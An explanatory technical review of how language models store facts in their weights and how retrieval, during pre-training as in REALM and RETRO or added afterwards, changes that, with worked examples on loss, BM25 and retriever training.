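# Retrieval during pre-training versus retrieval and search added afterwards in language models

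## How language models store facts and where retrieval can enter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Much of what those documents state about the world ends up in the weights, so the model can complete "The capital of France is" without looking anything up. Researchers call this store parametric memory. Facts can also be stored outside the network in a database of ordinary text, from which a search component called the retriever fetches passages.

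Most deployed systems use both facts stored in their weights and retrieval, and the disagreement is about when to connect the two. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), a DeepMind model that consults a database throughout pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. One attraction of this approach is that weights storing fewer facts might have more room for reasoning. Most developers since then have pre-trained on plain text and added search later. Comparing the two approaches requires some understanding of how facts get into the weights, which starts with the training objective.

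### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of what comes next, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the token that does come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the penalty, or loss, as

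loss = −log p(correct next token)

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 nats, near-certainty gives a loss close to zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training averages the loss over a batch of text and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

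Pre-training repeats this step over a huge text collection. Any later training is called post-training. It typically includes tuning on example requests with good responses, then reinforcement learning or a similar method that steers the model towards responses people prefer.

In the sentence "Dante Alighieri was born in May 1265", a language model must predict the year from the words up to "May". For simplicity, we treat "1265" as a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.001, as it would by spreading its probability evenly over a thousand candidate years, the loss at that position is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats. If the same model first reads a passage that states the year and then gives "1265" a probability of 0.9, the loss drops to −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats.

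Training teaches the model different things in the two cases. Without the passage, the preceding words don't determine the year, so the only way for the model to do much better on this sentence next time is to link the name Dante to the number 1265 in its weights. With the passage, the year is already in the input, so the model can reach a low loss by learning to read the passage, which means matching it to the right man and choosing his birth year over his death year.

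Retrieving the passage weakens the incentive to memorise the year but does not remove it. For this loss, the push on the correct token's raw score (the number that the network converts into a probability) equals one minus the token's current probability. The push is 0.999 without the passage and 0.1 with it, or about ten times weaker, and a model could still cut the remaining tenth of a nat of loss by memorising the year as well. The passage also barely helps predict tokens such as "was" and "in", which any fluent model predicts from grammar.

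Papers usually report a model's average loss in some converted form. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. For the Dante token alone, it is 1,000 without the passage and about 1.1 with it. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise using it only to compare models that split text the same way. For most of their text-prediction tests, Borgeaud and colleagues prefer bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. The number of bytes is the same however a model splits the text. The four digits of "1265" take up four bytes, so the loss on the year is about 2.5 bits per byte without the passage and 0.04 with it.

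### Storing a fact and learning a pattern

A language model lowers its training loss by learning both general knowledge, which it can reuse across many texts, and specific facts, which it rarely can. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. Knowing that a person has a mother and was born at some place and time helps with every biography, but knowing Napoleon's exact birth date, his birthplace of Ajaccio and his mother's name helps with almost nothing else.

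Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draw a similar distinction between spelling, where examples reveal a pattern, and birthdays, where there is no pattern to find. They derive a minimum error rate for facts of the second kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers instead of admitting ignorance. The intuition comes from an old statistical method that uses the share of observations appearing only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed altogether. Dante's birth year is an easy case because it appears on many pages, so any large model will have seen it often. The estimate matters more for a minor poet with two mentions. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on invented concepts, it is well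 established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the pre-training data.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show the order in which the two kinds of learning happen. They trained small models, of about 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthdate, a birthplace and a university. They then tested the models with descriptions of the same people in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so that reciting a training sentence would not help.

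The models first learned the overall distribution of answers, such as which birthdates and cities occur and how often. Their loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that has every general statistic but no information about any individual. The models began to link particular people to particular attributes only after this plateau, and its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the Dante sentence, a model on the plateau would have learned that a year comes next and which years are plausible, but nothing that singles out 1265.

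Zucchet and colleagues use "knowledge" for the link between a name and a value, whatever the wording, and "memorisation" for remembering an exact sentence. In the debate over retrieval, people tend to use "memorising" for both, but the first sense matters most.

It is harder to say how much of a model's success comes from specific facts it has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have seen the answer or done the multiplication. They therefore count the information a model holds about a specific text as memorised only if it goes beyond what a reference model of the general distribution provides.

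Researchers measured how much models can store by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model gets right must be memorized. Models in the GPT family stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on its own small models and found about 0.8. In both cases, capacity grew roughly linearly with parameter count, so the linear relationship seems more reliable than the exact number of bits per parameter. Storing one year out of a thousand possible years takes about ten bits, which would require about three parameters at the higher rate and thirteen at the lower if storage were perfectly efficient.

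Parametric memory is usually tested closed-book, meaning that the model answers questions without access to external text. An open-book test supplies a passage. The distinction matters when comparing systems because a closed-book score reflects only the model's weights, while the perplexity of a model with a database attached reflects both the weights and the database.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used closed-book and open-book tests to study where facts sit in the weights. Working mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model, they split its weight matrices into components and removed those that respond most strongly to text the model had memorised word for word. This reduced recitation, as intended, but also worsened closed-book recall of facts. Open-book answering and logical reasoning held up.

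That is decent evidence that recalling a fact and reading it from supplied text use partly different weights. But the edit also made arithmetic worse, so it did not cleanly separate facts from reasoning. Merullo and colleagues place facts somewhere between verbatim recitation and general reasoning.

### How a retriever finds a passage

A retriever takes a query, scores the passages in a collection against it and returns the best ones. The older way to score is by shared words. BM25, the most common formula of this kind, adds up one term for each word in the query:

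score = sum over query words of log(N / df) × tf / (k(1 − b + b·L) + tf)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, df is the number that contain the word, tf is how often the word occurs in the document being scored, and L is that document's length relative to the average. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of Shakespeare's 37 plays, it is 1.57 for "Romeo", which occurs in one play, and zero for "sweet", which occurs in all of them.

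Because of the fraction, each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k at 1.2 and a document of average length, the factor is 0.45 for one occurrence of a word and 0.89 for ten. The setting b controls how much the formula penalises long documents, which would otherwise score higher because they contain more words. An inverted index is a lookup table that lists the documents containing each word, so the system can skip documents that share no word with the query.

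BM25 fails when the query and the passage use different words for the same thing. If the query is "Dante born", a passage that mentions the poet's "birth" gets no score for "born". Embeddings address this. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text, and training places texts with similar meanings close together. The system embeds every passage in advance and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds only the query and finds the nearest stored vectors, which is called nearest-neighbour search. A network that processed the query and a passage together would estimate relevance more accurately, but it would have to run once per passage for every query, so in practice developers use such networks only to re-rank a short list.

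Comparing a query with billions of vectors one by one would also take too long. Search libraries therefore return approximate matches, and their search time grows much more slowly than the collection. Borgeaud and colleagues could query a database of 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds. They split the text into chunks of 64 tokens and embedded each chunk with BERT, an older Google network for analysing text. The chunks closest to the query are called its neighbours.

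Embedding search is weak at matching exact strings. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*, notes that searching by meaning alone misses things like product codes, and that many commercial systems also run BM25 and merge the two lists of results.

### When retrieval enters, and what training can teach

Developers can connect a retriever throughout pre-training, in post-training, or only when someone uses the finished model. The Dante example shows why this choice could matter. If the database is available throughout pre-training, the model receives the passage about Dante along with the sentence about him, so the pressure to memorise is weaker from the start. RETRO works this way, as does the earlier REALM, which Google researchers released in 2020.

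If retrieval is added in post-training, the model has already been trained on the sentence without retrieved passages, perhaps many times, and has stored what it could. Post-training can still change how the model uses retrieved passages. In one version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers collect questions with retrieved passages and correct answers, then tune the model to answer from the passages.

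Adding retrieval only when the model is used requires no training. In basic retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program runs the search and puts the best passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model has to work out which ones help. kNN-LM instead looks up contexts similar to the current one and combines the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction of the next token. Developers can attach kNN-LM to any model, but Borgeaud and colleagues argue that the network's ability to reason about the retrieved text is limited because the network never processes that text.

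The phrase "learning to retrieve" also causes confusion because it can mean any of three abilities. The first is picking relevant documents, which the retriever does. A general-purpose embedding network finds text on similar subjects, which may not contain the answer. DPR, a retriever for question answering, learned from examples to embed questions near the passages that answer them. REALM trained its retriever using the language model's own loss. This required searching the database during training and periodically re-embedding it, which severely limits the method's scale, as Borgeaud and colleagues note.

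The language model itself can also decide when to search and what to ask for. The dialogue system BlenderBot 2.0 learned to write internet queries from human conversations paired with search queries. Zhao and colleagues' models can pause mid-sentence to issue a query made up of a name and a relation, such as "Dante" and "birth date".

The remaining ability is using the retrieved text. Zhao and colleagues found that small models with ordinary RAG often struggled to do this and that irrelevant material could distract them.

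In RETRO, training improves how the language model uses retrieved text but not how that text is found. The retriever's weights are frozen, so it doesn't get better at picking documents while the language model trains. The language model doesn't control the search either. A fixed rule looks up neighbours for every chunk of text, and Borgeaud and colleagues ran all of these lookups before training and saved the results with the data. When a RETRO model has to predict Dante's birth year, the only retrieved passages available are the neighbours of earlier chunks, which were chosen for their similarity to text that may not have mentioned a birth, and the model cannot search for the date itself.

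## The argument for retrieval during pre-training

Borgeaud and colleagues write that adding parameters to a language model helps because the model does more computation and memorises more of its training data. With RETRO, they set out to separate these two effects by attaching a very large memory to a model without adding much computation. In the slides for a conference talk, *RETRO*, the team described the effects as more memorisation and better generalisation, and asked whether they could increase memorisation without the extra parameters.

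The paper presents retrieval as a complement to building larger models. A more ambitious argument holds that a model which looks things up throughout pre-training will end up with weights better suited to reasoning. It has six premises:

1. A model's weights can hold only a limited number of facts.
2. The next-token loss rewards a model for storing facts in its weights.
3. If the model can consult a database during training, much of that reward disappears.
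4. The model puts the freed capacity to work on reasoning.
5. Later training cannot cheaply produce the same result.
6. The gain exceeds the cost of retrieving throughout pre-training.

The argument depends on all six premises. If freed capacity does not go to reasoning (premise 4), a database still supplies facts, but so does ordinary RAG. If post-training can produce the same result with little compute (premise 5), developers have little reason to add retrieval earlier. Premises 1 and 2 describe ordinary models, so researchers have been able to test them without building a retrieval system.

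### How many facts fit in the weights

Counting facts requires a unit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. They measure a collection of such facts by the smallest number of bits that could record it. They then trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. The values were random and independent, so the bits for one person add up:

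log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 + log₂ 2 ≈ 47.6

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so it adds no information. With 10 million people, recording which of the 160 million possible names exist takes roughly another 4 bits per person. Their biographies therefore hold about 516 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to estimate how many bits it had captured, then divided by its number of parameters. With enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. At that rate, storing the facts about the 10 million people takes about 258 million parameters, or 26 per person. The models could also use what they had stored, for example to answer questions about a person after fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues' higher figure of 3.6 bits comes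 from random strings, which a model only has to reproduce. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures capacity fell to about 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the 100 exposures but mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful token, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

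These numbers support premise 1, but how much the limit matters depends on what the model is supposed to know. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Web training sets can be much larger. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At their 3.6 bits per parameter, it could retain about 0.002 bits per token, so it must lose nearly everything specific in that text.

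### Which facts a model keeps

If the loss rewards storing facts, a model should best store the facts it sees most often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question asking where Dante was born. The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 questions, only a third of the documents they checked contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

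Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Questions about rare things do not seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who could see the background text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the original model had also got wrong.

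That is good evidence for premise 2: connections that come up often enough end up in the weights.

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that competitive accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. A later estimate for a related task is a thousand times smaller. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, assuming 100 passes over the facts. The tasks differ, and BLOOM is an old model family, but repetition probably accounts for much of the gap, since Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions each had fewer than 100 relevant documents. For facts like these, limited space in the weights may matter less than the difficulty of learning from a few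 scattered examples.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of that difficulty. They first studied a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for a fixed number of features, meaning internal signals useful for a task. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to that task

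Suppose one task makes up 40% of the data and another 1%, and the contributions of each task's features fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01, while the common task's sixth feature has a utility of 0.4/36, or about 0.011. A network with room for six features therefore uses all of them for the common task and never learns the rare one, however long it trains.

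In the experiments, small networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, but updates from the common tasks erased this progress before the next appearance. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates and they kept their progress on the rare task. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches (1,280 steps in one run) and then presented all the missed examples at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. The small networks forgot the task between appearances, while the larger ones built on what they had learned.

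They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, inserting two artificial tasks at controlled rates. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. These models also solved examples held out of training, so they had learned rules as well as instances.

This gives premise 4 a plausible mechanism. If a database supplied common facts, those facts would produce weaker updates, and a small model might retain rare skills as a larger one does. But Huang and colleagues did not test retrieval, and the tasks they inserted were skills. They also suggest the simpler remedy of showing the model the rare task more often.

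### Why lookup needs fewer parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that the number of facts a model can store is limited by its parameter count, while a model that can query a database has no such limit. The limit on storage comes down to counting. Suppose that a model must know one attribute for each of F people, and that the attribute has V possible values. There are V^F possible sets of facts. A model that answers from its weights alone gives a fixed answer to each question, so each set of facts needs different weights. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. To be able to learn any of the possible sets, it therefore needs

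2^(bP) ≥ V^F, or P ≥ F × log₂ V / b

Storing the birth years of a million people, with a thousand possible years, takes a minimum of about 620,000 16-bit parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it takes about 5 million. Either way, storing birth years for twice as many people takes twice as many parameters.

A model with a database has an easier task. It copies the name from the question into a query, adds the attribute in the right format, and copies the result into its answer. None of these steps gets harder as the number of people grows. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) states a theorem that some transformer of a fixed size can do this for any number of people.

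The team checked both results on small models, some of which could query a database while others had to rely on their weights. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest model that reached 95% recall. The required size grew in proportion to the number of facts for models without the database, but levelled off for models that had it.

In the same experiments, models with a database still memorised the facts when there were few of them. They did not learn to write general queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen, until the number of facts passed a threshold. These findings complicate premise 3, because they suggest that access to a database does not stop a model from storing facts while that is still easy.

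The other finding is that related facts took fewer parameters to store. The counting argument predicts this when one fact follows from another, as a person's work city follows from their employer. Real facts are often related, so the bound overstates how many parameters a model needs to store them. But models do not always use these relationships to save space. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, facts that a model could have derived from other facts competed for space about as much as unrelated facts did.

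The proof assumes that the database returns the right answer to any well-formed query, but searching ordinary text is much less reliable. The proof also does not show when a model should learn to search. Houliston and colleagues found that teaching finished models to use a tool worked better than fine-tuning facts into them. This supports looking facts up, but it also suggests that a model can learn to do so after pre-training.

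### Karpathy, Dean and Morris on what to store

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known case for storing less. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that people's poor memory for text helps them by forcing them to look for patterns. Language models can recite passages from their training data, which he thinks distracts them. He would like a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts. He guessed that about a billion parameters might be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in leading models at the time.

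Karpathy therefore accepts something close to premises 1, 2 and 4, but his route to the cognitive core differs from RETRO's. He thinks a random web page is mostly rubbish, so developers need enormous models to compress the training data, and most of that compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". He suggested using capable models to filter the data down to its useful parts and then training a small model, probably by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

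Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, took a more moderate position on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026. He said that storing obscure facts a model could look up is a poor use of "precious parameter space", and that he expects models that alternate between retrieving and reasoning to seem much more capable. But he also wants a model to know a fair amount about the world. For example, knowing the length of the Golden Gate Bridge gives it a sense of how long bridges are, while it can look up the length of a small bridge somewhere obscure.

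Dean's main example was an assistant that searches a user's email and photos. Google would not train its Gemini models on that data, so the retrieval can only happen when someone uses the model. For some specialist fields, such as health, he thought part of the knowledge should come from additional training on a large body of text. He also said that adding text in 200 more languages to Gemini's training mix might make the model worse at less common programming languages. He attributed this to the model seeing less text of other kinds, so the limit is partly training time.

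Jack Morris, who led the 3.6-bit measurement, argues for storing more information in the weights. In a November 2025 talk, *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, he said that long inputs make models slow and expensive to run, and that irrelevant text in the input makes their answers worse. He also described general-purpose embeddings that placed documents about Visa and Mastercard so close together that a search for one could return the other. Above all, he thinks retrieval works badly for questions whose answers depend on connections across many documents, and that a model that had learned the whole collection might find those connections.

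An example from Morris shows how difficult it is to train a model to learn a collection of documents. He trained a model on a 3M financial report until it could reproduce the text perfectly, then asked it for a poem about 3M. It wrote "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. More promising methods first generate many varied texts from the original documents, then train on those. Morris reported that one of these methods, using between 100 million and a billion tokens of generated text, beat GPT-4 on questions about the documents.

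Morris agrees with the others about capacity. When Anthropic's Claude correctly told him the capital of the smallest province in Tajikistan without searching, he called this a waste of space for a model meant to answer questions about a company's documentation. He would like to replace such facts with more useful ones. The three therefore disagree mostly about which facts a model should store. None of their proposals requires a model to retrieve during pre-training.

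### Objections to storing less

The first difficulty is that moving knowledge to a database may free little capacity. If the knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks fits in 7 billion parameters, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, moving all of it would free less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model. Models may also use capacity on the vast amount of incidental detail in web text, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk shows how badly such text can crowd out useful facts. But to free that capacity, the database has to cover the junk too, as RETRO's does by holding the training text itself. Cleaning the data, as Karpathy proposes, or simply labelling the good sources might recover much of the same capacity with less work.

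A second objection is that a model needs knowledge to know what to look up. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) point out in *KARLA* that population is an obvious thing to look up about Paris, whereas a model that knows nothing about "9-hydroxyrisperidone" cannot tell what to ask. Similarly, a model that doesn't know that two medicines can interact has no reason to search for an interaction. Karpathy concedes part of this point, saying that a model that has to look everything up cannot think in its head and so needs some basic curriculum of knowledge.

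One reply is that retrieval would leave most common knowledge in place. In the Dante example, having the passage in the input weakened the push to memorise the year by a factor of ten. As a crude estimate, a fact that appears 10,000 times with retrieval would then get as much push as one that appears 1,000 times without it. The model would still learn that fact well, and would mostly lose facts that appear only a handful of times. *KARLA* offers a more practical reply. Its lookups return a short description along with the answer, which gives the model information about the kind of thing it is dealing with. When its models write a query, they also choose from a short list of relations, 99 for one general knowledge base.

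These replies work for facts about a single thing, but less well for the medicines example, where the missing knowledge is a connection that nothing in the question suggests. Morris's point about questions that span many documents raises the same problem.

The hardest objection is that a model may have to memorise in order to generalise, as Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Real data contain many rare kinds of example, and a learner may see a kind only once before it has to handle a new case of it. The learner can't tell whether an odd example is an error or its only sample of a kind it will see again, so if it doesn't memorise odd examples, it will do worse on new cases.

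Work on language models suggests the same. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models had memorised some of their training strings, by two different measures, when they had learned a language best. Huang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from experiments in which models that retained rare examples for longer could go on to learn the rule behind them.

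One reply is that a model learns nothing general from a fact such as Dante's birth year, so it loses little by leaving the fact in a database. In some cases the database may even serve the purpose that Feldman attributes to memory, by supplying the one similar example when a new case comes up.

But a database of ordinary text contains examples of skills as well as facts. If RETRO's neighbours include a worked solution to a similar problem, the model can lower its loss by copying from it, which weakens the incentive to learn the method, just as retrieving Dante's birth year weakens the incentive to memorise it. Retrieval could therefore give a model less practice in reasoning while freeing up capacity for it, and the argument holds only if the gain in capacity outweighs the lost practice.

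Karpathy's analogy with human memory raises a further problem. If poor memory makes people look for patterns, limited capacity might be what pushes a model to generalise. Morris and colleagues found something like this in models trained on real text, which memorised until their capacity was full and then began to learn reusable patterns. If so, freeing space in a model of the same size could make it generalise less, and a smaller model with a database would be the better design.

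### What would test the other four premises

Testing premises 3 to 6 requires models that retrieve. Researchers can test whether a database removes the reward for storing facts (premise 3) by switching retrieval off after training and seeing how much the model still knows. When Borgeaud and colleagues did this, RETRO predicted text only slightly worse than an ordinary model, which suggests that its weights still stored much of what an ordinary model's weights store.

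Testing whether freed capacity goes to reasoning (premise 4) requires comparing a model pre-trained with retrieval to an ordinary model on reasoning tasks, with about the same training computation for both. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* provides indirect support, because models that learned sentiment analysis and logical inference alongside facts remembered fewer of the facts. The two kinds of learning competed in that setting, but the experiment tested whether learning other tasks reduces fact memorization, not whether memorizing fewer facts improves reasoning.

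Premise 5 depends on how well developers can add retrieval to finished models. Borgeaud and colleagues did this themselves with good results, and *KARLA* also starts from finished models. Premise 6 concerns the extra computation needed to search during training and to rebuild the model whenever the retrieval system changes.

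## How retrieval is built into pre-training: REALM and RETRO

A model that retrieves throughout pre-training needs search results for nearly every passage it trains on, which in a large run means billions of lookups. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) places REALM among the first systems to attempt this, and RETRO followed almost two years later. REALM trains its retriever along with the language model, but RETRO does not, which lets it search a database hundreds of times larger.

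### How REALM trains its retriever

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a masked language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Given "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", it should answer "pound". Its database is English Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into about 13 million passages of up to 288 tokens.

REALM does not commit to a single passage. The probability it gives an answer is an average over the passages that the retriever might pick, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick each one:

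p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) × p(z | x)

Here x is the text with the gap, y is the correct filling and z is a passage. The sum runs over all passages. The retriever gives p(z | x), its probability of choosing z for this text. The language model gives p(y | z, x), its probability for the correct filling after reading x and z together.

To get p(z | x), one network embeds x and another embeds z. The relevance score f(x, z) is the inner product of the two vectors, meaning that the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

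p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ exp f(x, z′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every passage z′. Reading 13 million passages for each gap is impractical, so in practice REALM keeps only the seven highest-scoring passages and an empty passage for gaps that need no outside facts.

In one example from Guu and colleagues, the model must fill in the blank in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle can be constructed with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a ___ prime. BERT, which has no retrieval, gave the correct answer, "Fermat", a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved a passage about the Fermat prime 257 and polygons with 257 sides, and with that passage its language model gave "Fermat" a probability of almost 1. Averaged over all eight candidate passages, the probability was 0.129, which implies that the retriever put only about 13% of its weight on passages that revealed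 the answer.

Training can raise that share, because every part of the sum is differentiable and the same step that adjusts the language model can adjust the retriever. Guu and colleagues show that the step pushes each passage's score up or down in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

The bracket is positive when the passage predicts the answer better than the average over all candidates, and negative when it does worse.

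Take the sentence "Dante Alighieri was born in May ___" with three candidates. The retriever gives a biography of Dante that states the year a probability of 0.2, a page about Florence 0.5 and a page about another poet 0.3. The language model gives "1265" a probability of 0.9 after reading the biography and 0.01 after reading either of the others. The average is then

p(y | x) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.188

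For the biography, r is (0.9 / 0.188 − 1) × 0.2, or about +0.76. It is −0.47 for the page about Florence and −0.28 for the other poet. The retriever will therefore rank the biography higher next time, although nobody has labelled it as relevant. Equivalently, r is a document's share of the total minus the probability the retriever gave it. The biography contributed 0.18 of the total 0.188, or 96%, and the retriever had given it 20%.

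This learning signal was fragile. Guu and colleagues placed the gaps on names and dates, which usually take outside knowledge to predict. When they placed them on random tokens instead, REALM's accuracy on a set of development questions fell from 38.2% to 32.3%. They also had to train the retriever beforehand on the simpler task of matching a sentence to the passage it came from. Otherwise, it would return irrelevant passages, the language model would learn to ignore them, and the retriever would get no useful signal and never improve. Finally, whenever a training sentence came from a Wikipedia passage, they removed that passage from the candidates. It contains the sentence with the gap filled in, so a retriever that could pick it would mostly learn to match strings.

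### Why REALM has to keep rebuilding its index

Each training step changes the network that embeds the passages, so after one step all 13 million stored vectors are slightly wrong.

REALM updates its index during pre-training by running two jobs in parallel. One trains the model. The other takes a snapshot of the current weights, re-embeds every passage, and builds a new index for the training job about once every 500 steps. Over the 200,000 steps of pre-training, that comes to around 400 rebuilds and more than 5 billion passage embeddings. Training used 64 of Google's TPU chips, and embedding used another 16.

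Between rebuilds, REALM uses the old index only to pick candidate passages, then recalculates their scores with the current weights. An outdated index can therefore make REALM miss a good passage, but it doesn't affect the scores of the passages it finds. Still, an index 30 times staler reduced accuracy on the development questions to 28.7%, below the 31.3% that the same system reached without REALM's pre-training.

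More recent systems have the same problem. *OpenRAG* (2025) tested a variant that rebuilt its index about every 5,000 steps, and attributes the variant's weaker learning to training query vectors against outdated document vectors. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025), training stops until the new index is ready.

### What REALM's score showed

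Guu and colleagues tested REALM on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short answers. A response counts as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly. REALM reached 40.4%, the best result at the time, with 330 million parameters. T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that answered without retrieving any text, reached 34.5%. ORQA, an earlier system fine-tuned the same way but without REALM's pre-training, reached 33.3%.

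That score is now out of date, and REALM itself soon exceeded it. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, took the same pre-trained model, reproduced a score of 39.4% and raised it to 44.8% without changing the architecture. They fine-tuned with larger batches and exact search, used passages that people had marked as containing the answer, and let the model read 100 passages per question instead of five. These changes, all made after pre-training, added over 5 points, compared with the 7 points that separate REALM from ORQA.

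Guu and colleagues also tested which part of the system benefited from pre-training with retrieval. Before fine-tuning on questions, they reset the retriever, the reading network (the part that predicts the answer), or both to their state before that pre-training. On the development questions, the full system scored 38.2% and the system with both parts reset scored 31.3%. Keeping only the improved retriever gave 37.4%, and keeping only the improved reading network gave 35.3%. Pre-training had improved both parts, but the better retriever alone accounts for most of the difference.

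This is weak evidence for or against the argument about reasoning capacity, because a retriever can improve without the language model's own weights changing in a useful way. REALM's reading network also started from BERT's finished weights, so it had already completed ordinary pre-training before it was given any retrieved passages. RETRO is closer to the proposal because Borgeaud and colleagues usually trained it from scratch.

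### RETRO's database and its neighbours

In their conference slides, Borgeaud and colleagues say they could go from Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens to a database of about 2 trillion because they used a frozen retriever, ran the search as a preprocessing step, and stored chunks instead of single tokens.

Each database entry has a key for searching and a value for reading. The value is ordinary text, consisting of a 64-token chunk N and its continuation F, the next 64 tokens in the original document. The key is an embedding of N alone, computed by averaging the vectors BERT produces for its tokens.

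When the model trains on a chunk C, RETRO measures how far C is from each stored chunk:

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

To compare two vectors, RETRO subtracts one from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. The two closest entries become the neighbours of C, written Ret(C). In a test restricted to Wikipedia, the neighbours tended to come from articles two or three links away from the one being read, whereas random pairs of articles are more than five links apart. So BERT finds related text even though it wasn't trained to.

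Returning the continuation matters because the model has to predict what comes after C. Cai and Zou (2022), in *Retrieval-based Language Models*, a Princeton lecture, explain that if the neighbour N were identical to C, its continuation F would be the text the model is about to predict. In practice the match is usually looser. Borgeaud and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia article on the 2021 novel *Great Circle*, written after they had built the database. A chunk about the novel's reviews retrieved passages about reviews of other novels, whose continuations mentioned *Publishers Weekly*. The article's next chunk mentioned it too, and RETRO predicted those tokens much better with the neighbours than without them. RETRO had no facts about *Great Circle* to look up, but the neighbours showed how similar articles continue.

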